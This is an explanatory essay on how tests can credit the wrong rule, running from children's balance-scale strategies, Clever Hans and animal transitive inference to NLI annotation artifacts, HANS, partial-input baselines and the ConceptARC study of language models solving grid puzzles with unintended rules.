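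Adults also use a variety of methods before they find the rule. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well trained 22 university students who did not know the correct rule and had them explain each prediction. All the students realised early on that weight and distance both mattered, but their methods before finding the rule included reasoning from particular problems and calculations that worked for only some arrangements.

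Limiting the answer choices can also hide children's misunderstandings. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked children separately what each side of the scale would do. Nine of the 20 children aged four or five predicted at least one impossible movement, such as both sides going down, while none of the 20 aged nine or ten did. The usual three choices would have forced the younger children to give a physically possible answer, and researchers using Siegler's scoring would then have looked for a rule about weight and distance in it. The sample was small, and asking about each side separately may have suggested to some children that the sides could move independently, although the older children heard the same questions and were not misled.

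### Testing the list

Siegler's cut-off can also fail to separate Rules I and II, which disagree on only the four distance problems. A child who gets two of those right and otherwise follows both rules has two discrepancies from each, so both rules would meet the cut-off of fewer than four. In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Jansen and van der Maas objected that the criterion was arbitrary and proposed a statistical test to replace it.

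Latent class analysis assumes that the children belong to a number of groups that nobody can observe directly. Each group has its own probability of giving each answer to each problem. If r₁, …, rₙ are a child's answers to n problems, the probability of that whole set of answers is

P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c)

where the sum runs over all the groups c, and P(c) is the share of children in group c. The researcher fits the model with one group, then two, then three, and chooses the number that gives the best fit after a penalty for complexity. Only then does the researcher look at what each group does. If one group nearly always says "balance" on distance problems and chooses the side with more weight on conflict problems, its members are behaving as Rule I predicts. The rules don't have to be on a list beforehand, and the probabilities leave room for slips.

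Jansen and van der Maas fitted latent class models to the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found groups that followed rules, but some of the rules were not Siegler's, and no group used the correct one. They also tried the models on answers from a neural network that McClelland had trained on the balance scale. The network contained no explicit rules and learned by making small adjustments to the strengths of its connections. McClelland and Jenkins had reported that it reproduced the essence of Siegler's findings, but the latent class models did not fit its answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe what it did. The stricter test therefore distinguished the network from the children, although both had seemed to move through Siegler's stages.

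Jansen and van der Maas's *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) provided a larger data set, covering ages 5 to 19. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, reanalysed the answers of 779 of these participants and found nine groups. Six had a clear rule. Three of these followed Siegler's Rules I, II and IV respectively, and a fourth used adding. The fifth went mainly by distance, and the sixth thought that the side with the smaller distance would go down. The other three groups were hard to interpret, and the model could not assign children to them with much confidence.

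Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, question whether such groups exist. They point out that latent class analysis assumes separate groups from the start, and that its results can change with the constraints a researcher chooses. They think that children gradually become more sensitive to distance, and cite the finding that children do better when the products on the two sides are further apart, whereas a child who strictly followed one of Siegler's first two rules would treat all problems of the same type alike. van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, replied to other critics that Siegler's scoring is similar to a very restricted form of latent class analysis. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to go back to Siegler's scoring, but it doesn't address the objection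 that there may be no separate groups.

Better support for the classification comes from outside the test, in how children respond to training. In a study of 420 children, Jansen and colleagues trained those who used Rule I or Rule II. Rule I users changed when given problems chosen to draw attention to what they were ignoring, but Rule II users did not. Telling children when they were wrong changed both groups, but two weeks later only the Rule I users had kept the change. This difference would be harder to explain, though not impossible, if the rules were just labels for points on a smooth scale.

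### Two rules with the same answers

Some rules give the same answers on every problem, so neither better items nor a better statistical model can tell them apart. Some children may solve conflict problems by imagining moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, taking off one weight at each step, until the weights or the distances on the two sides are equal. Researchers call this the buggy rule. With four weights on the first peg and two on the third, the larger pile becomes three weights on the second peg and then two on the third, so the child says that the scale will balance. Each step lowers the weight by one and raises the distance by one, which leaves their sum unchanged. The child therefore always gives the same answer as a child who adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums.

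The buggy rule and adding need not take the same time, since the buggy rule takes more steps when a pile must be moved several pegs than when it must be moved one. *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003) reports an experiment in which 191 people aged 6 to 22 solved the problems on a computer. Their response times supported the buggy rule, not adding. The times also changed the description of Rule II. Children using it were unexpectedly slow on conflict problems, which they should have been able to answer by comparing only the weights. They seemed to consider the distance too, even when they did not use it correctly. Response times are still indirect evidence, because interpreting them depends on assumptions about how long each mental step should take.

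Many children also switch rules during a test, so a single label describes at most part of their test. Jansen and colleagues report that children who used Rule I, adding or the buggy rule were fairly consistent across different parts of a test, but that some children alternated between Rules II and III, and users of Rule III also mixed in other rules. In an earlier experiment that Schapiro and McClelland describe, 314 children answered a series of distance problems in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Twenty-six began to take distance into account partway through and kept doing so, while another 18 started and then went back to ignoring it. In a control series where the distances stayed the same, nine children also changed partway and did not change back.

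The label also doesn't transfer well to other tasks. Siegler used the same approach with other problems that require children to multiply two quantities, and the four rules described performance there too. But McClelland and Jenkins note that the same child might use Rule III on one task and Rule I on another. A child's rule for the balance scale is therefore weak evidence about the child's proportional reasoning in general, which many researchers use the task to measure.

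Even on the balance scale, the rules children use may depend on how the test is given. Hofman and colleagues also analysed answers from an online game in which children had 20 seconds for each problem, found out immediately whether they were right, and won or lost rewards. Among 566 children they found four groups, none of which matched the rules from earlier studies. Most children seemed to take rough account of both weight and distance, and they did better when the products of weight and distance on the two sides were further apart. No group had mastered the correct rule, although many children had already played hundreds of rounds. The players were also generally younger than the children who took the paper test, so the researchers could not tell whether the game, the practice or the age difference was responsible.

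## Clever Hans and language benchmarks that can be answered without the question

Siegler chose balance-scale problems that separated rules he already had in mind. The people who tested the horse Hans in Berlin in 1904 had a harder job, because nobody could name a rule other than arithmetic that Hans might be using. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him with bread, carrots and a counting frame. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, spelled words, identified musical notes and gave the weekday for a date. In September 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf ruled out deliberate signals and every kind of unintended signal then known.

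### Who knew the answer, and whom Hans could see

Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then took over the testing. In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, he describes how he put up a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard and got Hans used to him. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. A horse that could read a number should answer correctly either way.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
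|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Find a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst alternated trials where the questioner knew the answer with trials where he didn't, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures. Hans still got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when no questioner knew the answer, but his keeper was standing nearby, happened to know those four dates, and could have cued him.

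Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. He stood where Hans could not see him and asked for a number, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89 per cent of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Pfungst counted separately another 11 trials in which Hans strained to look and nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner.

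With a smaller pair of blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see anyone. He got 72 per cent of those right, compared with 24 per cent of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nobody. Von Osten had counted unclear trials as ones in which Hans saw nobody. Doing so here would raise his score without sight to about 53 per cent, and Hans would seem not to need to see anyone.

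By then Pfungst had spotted the signal. Without meaning to, people who had just asked a question leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches checked whether the questioner's head moved before Hans's hoof. It clearly did for Pfungst and another questioner, but less clearly for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest and who refused a third round of measurements. The better evidence is that Hans failed when Pfungst suppressed the movement, and tapped any number Pfungst chose when he made it on purpose.

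Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count. The trials show only that he did not count during them, since a horse that could both count and read the questioner's signal might have relied on the signal because it was easier. But such a horse should have fallen back on counting when the signal disappeared. Hans instead tapped 14 times when the answer was 8 and 17 times when it was 10, and as far as Pfungst could tell, he never looked at the things he was supposed to count.

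### Choosing B over D

An animal can also seem to reason when nobody is giving it signals. Transitive inference means concluding from A > B and B > C that A > C. To test a pigeon for it, researchers reward the bird for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. A against E would be a poor test because choosing A was always rewarded and choosing E never was. B and D were each rewarded in one pair and not in the other, so a preference for B looks like transitive inference. Monkeys, rats, pigeons, crows and fish have shown this preference.

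Reward history can produce the same choice. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, explains that an item may gain some value from the item it appears with. B appears with A, which is always rewarded, while D appears with C, which is rewarded only some of the time. Zentall and Sherburne trained pigeons on just two unconnected pairs. In one, A was always rewarded and B never was, and in the other, C was rewarded half the time and D never was. The pigeons later preferred B to D, although they had no premises from which to infer anything.

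Rewards do not explain every result, though. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lazareva and Wasserman gave pigeons hundreds of extra trials of D against E, so that D had been rewarded far more often than B. Computer models that learned only from rewards then did no better than chance or favoured D, but the pigeons still chose B. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* (Giurfa, Lee and Macri, 2025) controlled exactly how often each smell came with sugar, and found that bees had no preference between B and D. Pigeons may also differ from one another, since Drake University's *relational learning* page describes brain damage that impaired only those pigeons that were not relying on reward values.

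Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tests of language models need controls like these, and they tried some on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. According to the submitted draft of *Position*, the model was always right when the prompt gave a simple chain of three items. It got 97 per cent right with a longer list of animals in order of size, 92 per cent with random strings of characters, and 78 per cent when the prompt put the animals in the wrong order of size. The drop to 78 per cent suggests that the model's knowledge of real animals interfered with an inference that should have depended only on the prompt. In the version closest to the experiments on animals, the model chose between two unrelated words and was told after each choice whether it was right. It mastered the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials, but got only 40 per cent of the new pairs right,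 when guessing would give 50.

The failure with unrelated words is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feedback never made it explicit that the words had an order. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who showed no awareness of what the task required also did no better than chance, but Zentall describes another in which awareness made no difference. Controls can be unfair to the test-taker. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs that failed a test of tracking hidden objects because the container used to move the object distracted them.

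Simple learning can also lead to a rule that really is transitive. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, show that a basic learning model trained on neighbouring pairs gives each item j a number r(j), and judges a new pair by

f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k)

The model picks j if the result is positive. If r(B) is greater than r(C) and r(C) is greater than r(D), then r(B) must be greater than r(D), so the model's choices always follow this order, even though nobody gave it a rule of logic.

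### Natural language inference without the premise

Researchers check language benchmarks by withholding part of the question from the model, much as Pfungst withheld the answer from the questioner. The best-known case is natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The results in this part date mainly from 2018 to 2020 and concern models much weaker than today's.

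One premise in SNLI, a large benchmark of this kind, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks. Someone who had never seen the premise could make a good guess at each label. A vague phrase like "at least" suggests entailment, a purpose that a photograph could not show suggests neutral, and "not" suggests contradiction.

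*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced some of these habits to the workers' instructions. In the instructions, the sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and its entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were two of the words most typical of the entailed hypotheses the workers then wrote. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses that were at least 12 words long, counting punctuation marks as words, were neutral.

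A partial-input baseline measures how far such clues go. Researchers train a model on the hypotheses and labels alone, then compare its test score with the score for always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did this for ten benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
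|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by crowd workers | 34% | 69% |
| MultiNLI | written by crowd workers | 35% | 56% |
| SPR | automatic templates | 65% | 87% |
| SciTail | science questions and answers | 60% | 67% |
| SICK | existing sentences changed by rules | 57% | 57% |
| DPR | sentences with a pronoun filled in | 50% | 50% |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result, 81 per cent, from a system that could use both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues got 67 per cent on SNLI with an even simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

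Answering correctly without the premise does not always indicate a defect in the benchmark. One SciTail hypothesis is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model that had learned this fact could reasonably predict that the hidden premise supports it. Poliak and colleagues accept that knowledge of the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but they object to success that comes from statistical quirks in how people wrote the data.

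A hypothesis-only score estimates how well a system can do by using cues in the hypothesis instead of the intended rule, so a score of 65 per cent on SNLI would have been almost no evidence of inference. The best systems in 2018 scored about 89 per cent, so they were probably using more than those cues, but no one could tell from the overall score how much of their success came from them.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

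The main objection to partial-input baselines is that they test the benchmark rather than the model people want to evaluate. A baseline that has learned to look for "not" shows that the cue exists, but another model trained on the same data might ignore it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, illustrates this distinction with pictures of birds. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, the background predicts the label, but it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it.

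Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into items that their hypothesis-only program got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"), then tested three stronger models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best model scored 93.4 per cent on the easy items and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. We would expect this difference if the model used the cues, but the easy items might also have been easier for a model that reasoned properly. The hard items also contained cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a cue for the neutral and entailment labels, because the remaining hypotheses that contain it have those labels.

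Pfungst settled the matter by producing the signal himself. The closest equivalent for a benchmark is to write items on which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer, like the problems that separate rules on the balance scale. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, with a test set named HANS after the horse. They suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In one item, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it.

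Models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on the half of HANS where overlap gave the correct answer. On the other half they mostly scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is hard to explain unless they were using overlap or something very like it. McCoy and colleagues found that the training data favoured this rule. Complete overlap went with entailment in 2,158 examples and with non-entailment in only 261. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models did much better, so the failure did not show that such models were unable to learn the difference.

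In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, with different random choices each time. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MultiNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on HANS items that swapped the doer and the receiver of an action. The MultiNLI scores alone would not have shown this difference.

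HANS depends on somebody having guessed the shortcut, whereas contrast sets require less guessing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test items that usually changed the right answer. One original film review, labelled negative, complains that the film fails to connect with its audience. The altered review keeps much of the wording but praises the film for creating a deep connection, so the correct label becomes positive. A model that has learned to associate particular words or topics with a label may label both reviews the same way. Across ten benchmarks, models did worse on the altered items, by as much as 25 per cent. Researchers later altered analogy puzzles in a related way to test large language models.

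A benchmark can contain cues even if a hypothesis-only model scores low on it. The word overlap that HANS tests is one such cue. Overlap depends on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect it, and could score at chance on a benchmark where overlap gave away every answer. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial data with simple patterns that no partial-input model could find. They then found such patterns in SNLI. Adding trivial information about the premise to a hypothesis-only model let it solve 15 per cent of the items that others had classed as hard.

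### Word counts that predict the answers

Large language models can do many tests without being trained on them, so they may never have had the chance to learn the superficial patterns that predict a test's answers. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) first tested whether such patterns were still there. They took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from moral judgement to law, and trained simple classifiers, which could not reason about these subjects, to predict the right answers. Most of the classifiers used only words, word fragments and adjacent pairs of either, while others used measures such as how readable a prompt was.

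The benchmarks had different numbers of answer choices, so Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts a score for chance:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

When two answers are equally common, chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so an accuracy of 60 per cent gives κ = 0.2 and 80 per cent gives κ = 0.6. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a κ above 0.2. Two of these, one about corporate lobbying and one about inferences about space, were above 0.6.

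They then compared how 44 language models did on items the classifiers got right and items they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items. The evidence is modest, because the p-values for these four families were between 0.05 and 0.1 after correction for the number of tests, and several other families had only two models each. Pacchiardi and colleagues also concede that the predictable items could simply be easier, and that testing this would require experiments that manipulate the cues. A model family that showed no difference might still be using other cues, since words and pairs of words are only a small sample of possible cues.

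### Answers without questions in newer models

Some recent papers still test older models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again uses a hypothesis-only baseline, built on ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (Bhullar, 2023) used a small version of the same model with contrast examples for SNLI. Such work helps improve training methods, but it gives little information about large models that answer questions without training on the benchmark.

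In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger hid the questions in three multiple-choice benchmarks and showed four language models only the answer choices. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this. The models could sometimes infer a likely question from the choices, and occasionally it matched the original.

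Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the check on models that write out their reasoning before answering, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. Reasoning improved the scores without the question in about half of the cases. The models often tried to reconstruct the missing question in their written reasoning, which passed the researchers' tests of whether it matched how the models reached their answers. They argue that success without the question is therefore not always a flaw. Reconstructing a chemistry question takes some knowledge of chemistry, unlike looking for the word "not". Reconstruction is still an unintended rule, and a benchmark's designers would have to read the reasoning, or at least hide the question, to find out how much of a model's score depends on it.

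## ConceptARC: correct grids from unintended rules

Asking a model for its rule along with its answer is a faster and more direct way to find out how it reached the answer than reading its reasoning. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute did this in 2025 with a set of grid puzzles, then classified the rules by hand.

### The puzzles

The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must apply the rule to it. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every task has a different logic, so that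 nobody can prepare for it. Solving one should take only "core knowledge" that children have by about the age of four, such as the concept of an object, basic counting and simple geometry.

Chollet also assumed that a simple combination of these ideas describes the pairs better than a complicated one. Writers of number-series questions rely on the same assumption.

The best program in a 2020 contest solved 21 per cent of ARC's hidden tasks, and the best in a 2024 contest solved about 54 per cent. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 88 per cent of a different set of 100 tasks at its high-effort setting. People average 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. All these scores count correct grids, whatever rule produced them.

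Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that a program which solves one ARC task about counting may have used some other strategy, so its success doesn't show that it can count. ConceptARC therefore has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "order", and three test grids for each task, which makes 480 problems. For the concept of sameness, one task keeps only the objects that have the same shape, another keeps only the lines that run in the same direction, and a third asks whether two halves of a grid are identical. The problems are meant to be easy for people. With three attempts at each, participants solved between 83 and 97 per cent of them, depending on the concept.

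In one task about top and bottom, each starting grid contains several coloured objects. The highest and the lowest disappear, and the rest stay where they are. A participant described the rule as "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Someone who understands this rule can apply it to any number of objects, whatever their size or colour.

### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 problems to o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received each problem either as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for the ten colours, or as an image. In some runs they could also write and run Python programs. They had one attempt at each problem and had to give both a grid and a rule in ordinary language. The human answers came from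 unpublished data of Moskvichev and colleagues, whose participants worked from images and described their rule only after getting a grid right.

One member of the team classified each rule and a second reviewed the decision. They called a rule correct-intended if it captured the idea that the task's designer had in mind, correct-unintended if it fitted the demonstrations without capturing that idea, and incorrect if it did not fit the demonstrations. The three models happened to give one of each for the task with the disappearing objects:

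- Claude removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, as intended.
- Gemini listed the objects from smallest to largest, settled ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and removed the first two on the list. This fits every demonstration by coincidence.
- o3 removed all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit every demonstration.

"Correct" in these labels refers only to the demonstrations. Gemini's rule produced the wrong grid when it came to the test.

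The table gives results for text problems, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the rule given with each.

| | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
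| People (from images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When only the grids were scored, o3 did slightly better than people. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about the same share for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. Such a rule can still produce a correct grid when few answers are plausible. In one task about horizontal and vertical lines, the answer was almost certain to be a light-blue line either along the top or down the right-hand side, so a solver guessing between the two would be right half the time.

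Checking o3's output grids identified some of its unintended rules but missed more than half of them. Based on the percentages, o3 gave an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations on about 137 of the 480 problems. About 76 of those rules led to the right grid and 61 to a wrong one. When o3 stated the intended rule, it got the grid right about 264 times out of 275.

Grid scores also distort the comparison between models. By the same calculation, Claude stated the intended rule on about 276 problems, one more than o3, although its grid score was 20 points lower. Claude often found the rule but failed to apply it or to format the answer as instructed. Beger and colleagues marked grids wrong for formatting errors such as stray brackets or commas. Accepting such answers would raise Claude's score from 55.0 to 59.2 per cent in this setting, and from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent in the setting without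 Python.

### Two rules that fit by accident

The digits in the text version were meant only as names for colours, but the models often treated them as quantities. One task shows a single row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and give the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. Three invented rows show when this works:

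| Row | Colours | Middle cell | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 8 8 | green, green, grey, light blue, light blue | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 | red, yellow, orange | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | orange, red, yellow | 2 | 4 |

In the top row, 5 is the only digit that occurs just once. In 2 4 7, every digit occurs once and 4 is the second smallest. The row 7 2 4 has the same cells in a different order, which distinguishes the two rules. Claude's rule still gives 4 because it doesn't depend on position, which is all the task is about. On the real test grid, Claude's rule gave the right answer, and so did a very similar rule from Gemini. A person looking at the colours would be unlikely to find such a rule, because nothing makes yellow larger than red.

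Other unintended rules do not involve digits. In a task about overlapping shapes, the solver has to tell which shape is at the bottom. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses them. Density is a clever proxy because a shape at the bottom is partly hidden, so it loses visible cells while the rectangle around it usually stays the same size.

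If a solid 3 × 3 square covers the centre of a solid 5 × 5 square, the lower square shows 16 of its 25 cells, a density of 0.64, and the upper one has a density of 1. Claude's rule correctly picks the lower square. If the upper shape is instead a plus sign three cells high and three wide, it fills five of the nine cells in its rectangle, a density of 0.56. The lower square then shows 20 of its 25 cells, a density of 0.80, so the rule wrongly picks the plus, which is on top.

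Claude's density rule fits the demonstrations, and Beger and colleagues found that it also works on the other test grids for the same task, so stricter scoring that required all three grids to be right would not have exposed it. The models relied on unintended rules most in problems about overlapping shapes. In the text versions of these problems, 71 per cent of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30 per cent across the 16 concepts.

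### The same puzzles as images

All three models did far worse when the problems came as images. Without Python, none of them got more than 7 per cent of the grids right. With it, o3 reached 29.2 per cent at medium effort, Claude 6.9 and Gemini 5.8. Python probably helped because the models could use it to analyse the image.

With the problems shown as images, the models did better this time at stating the rules than at producing the grids. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0 per cent of the problems, Gemini on 23.5 per cent and Claude on 14.4 per cent. Many of the failures came from misreading the image. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours, and these errors affected 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Reading an image is an auxiliary demand here, meaning that the task requires it but is not meant to test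 it.

For o3, the published percentages translate into these numbers of problems:

| o3, medium effort with Python | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid, intended rule | 264 | 98 |
| Right grid, no intended rule | 99 | 42 |
| Wrong grid, intended rule | 11 | 94 |
| Wrong grid, no intended rule | 106 | 246 |

With text, o3 got the grid right on 99 problems without stating the intended rule, and got it wrong on only 11 where it did state the rule. With images, those numbers were 42 and 94, so the grid score is too low overall. Trouble reading the images and drawing the grids does not explain the whole drop in score, because o3 also stated the intended rule less often, on 192 problems instead of 275. The images therefore made the rule harder to find, or at least harder to state.

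Producing the grid can be an auxiliary demand even in text. In tasks about cleaning up a pattern, the solver has to remove stray cells and copy everything else. o3 got 47 per cent of these grids right, compared with 89 per cent for people. Counting tasks often need only a short row as the answer, and o3 got 80 per cent of the counting tasks right, compared with 61 per cent for people.

### How much the comparison with people can bear

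The difference between 27 and 7 per cent depends on human judgement about what each rule means. To check how consistent these judgements were, four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8 per cent of the rules on average, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.70. That is good for this kind of judgement, but some classifications are debatable. In one task about inside and outside, Gemini changed the colour of a cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classified this rule as unintended because it depends on neighbouring cells instead of on whether one shape contains another, but having an open path to the edge is close to what "outside" means on a flat grid.

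The human data have a larger gap, because nearly 19 per cent of the rules that came with people's correct grids were unclear, missing or otherwise impossible to classify. The figure of 7 per cent is correct only if none of these rules was unintended or incorrect. Leaving them out raises it to about 9 per cent. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent, practically the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since a vague answer such as "I followed the pattern" more often reflects tiredness than an attempt to hide a rule, but the size of the difference between people and o3 is not known very precisely. Because participants described a rule only after a correct grid, there is no human figure to compare with o3's 61 wrong grids from unintended rules.

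A fairer objection is that the people saw pictures while the models read digits. People given rows of digits might also have started sorting and counting them. Beger and colleagues accept that this is untested, but reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction. Their reply is sound for that claim, but the difference in format still weakens the comparison between models and people.

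The results with images help a little because o3 had the same kind of input as the participants, and 30 per cent of its 140 correct grids still came without an intended rule. However, a model that misreads a picture may state a rule that looks like a shortcut but accurately describes the wrong grid.

The wording of the rules is consistent with the labels. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape", "line" or "square", while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. Beger and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they chose the words by hand after looking at the rules. The text format may account for some of the difference, since a solver given rows of numbers will naturally write about rows and numbers.

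The models' rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text problems three times without Python, each model's overall results stayed about the same, but a model's rule got the same label all three times on only 54 to 56 per cent of the problems. Children on the balance scale switched rules in a similar way. So o3 seems to have several candidate rules for a task, rather than one unintended rule, and to settle on different ones at different times. Across all its text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once on 412 of the 480 problems, or 86 per cent, far more than the 57 per cent in the single setting above. At least one person found the intended rule on 476 problems, but several people attempted each one.

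On most of the problems, o3 could evidently find the intended idea, so its difficulty was at least partly in choosing between rules that all fit the demonstrations. People who share the designers' habits find that choice easier.

### Whether the models used the rules they stated

A model's stated rule is useful evidence only if it is a faithful explanation, one that matches how the model produced its grid. There is good reason to doubt this, since a language model can add two numbers one way and then describe the school method instead. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each grid matched the one its stated rule would produce. On text problems, it did in 98.1 per cent of cases for o3, 94.5 per cent for Gemini and 92.4 per cent for Claude.

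That check is weaker than it looks in the cases that matter most, where a correct grid comes with an unintended rule. The grid then fits both the stated rule and the intended one, so o3 could have found the answer through the intended idea and described it badly, and the grid would still match the description.

o3's 61 wrong grids with unintended rules are better evidence, because the intended rule would have given different answers. With a match rate of 98.1 per cent, no more than about nine of o3's grids on the 480 problems disagreed with their stated rule, so roughly 50 or more of these 61 were the wrong grids that its stated rule would produce. It is hard to see why o3 would produce them unless it was following that rule or something very close to it. This doesn't prove that o3 also followed its stated rule whenever its grid was right, but it makes that more plausible than o3 having invented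 all the unintended rules afterwards.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models rely on the digits, replacing the digits should lower their accuracy. Beger and colleagues tested this in a small experiment on two of Chollet's benchmarks, the original ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) and its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark and so on, and left the tasks otherwise unchanged, so every intended rule still applied. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

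| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8 on ARC-AGI-2, a third of its score there. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted such models to the usual digits, and that the models may also be using the digits to take shortcuts.

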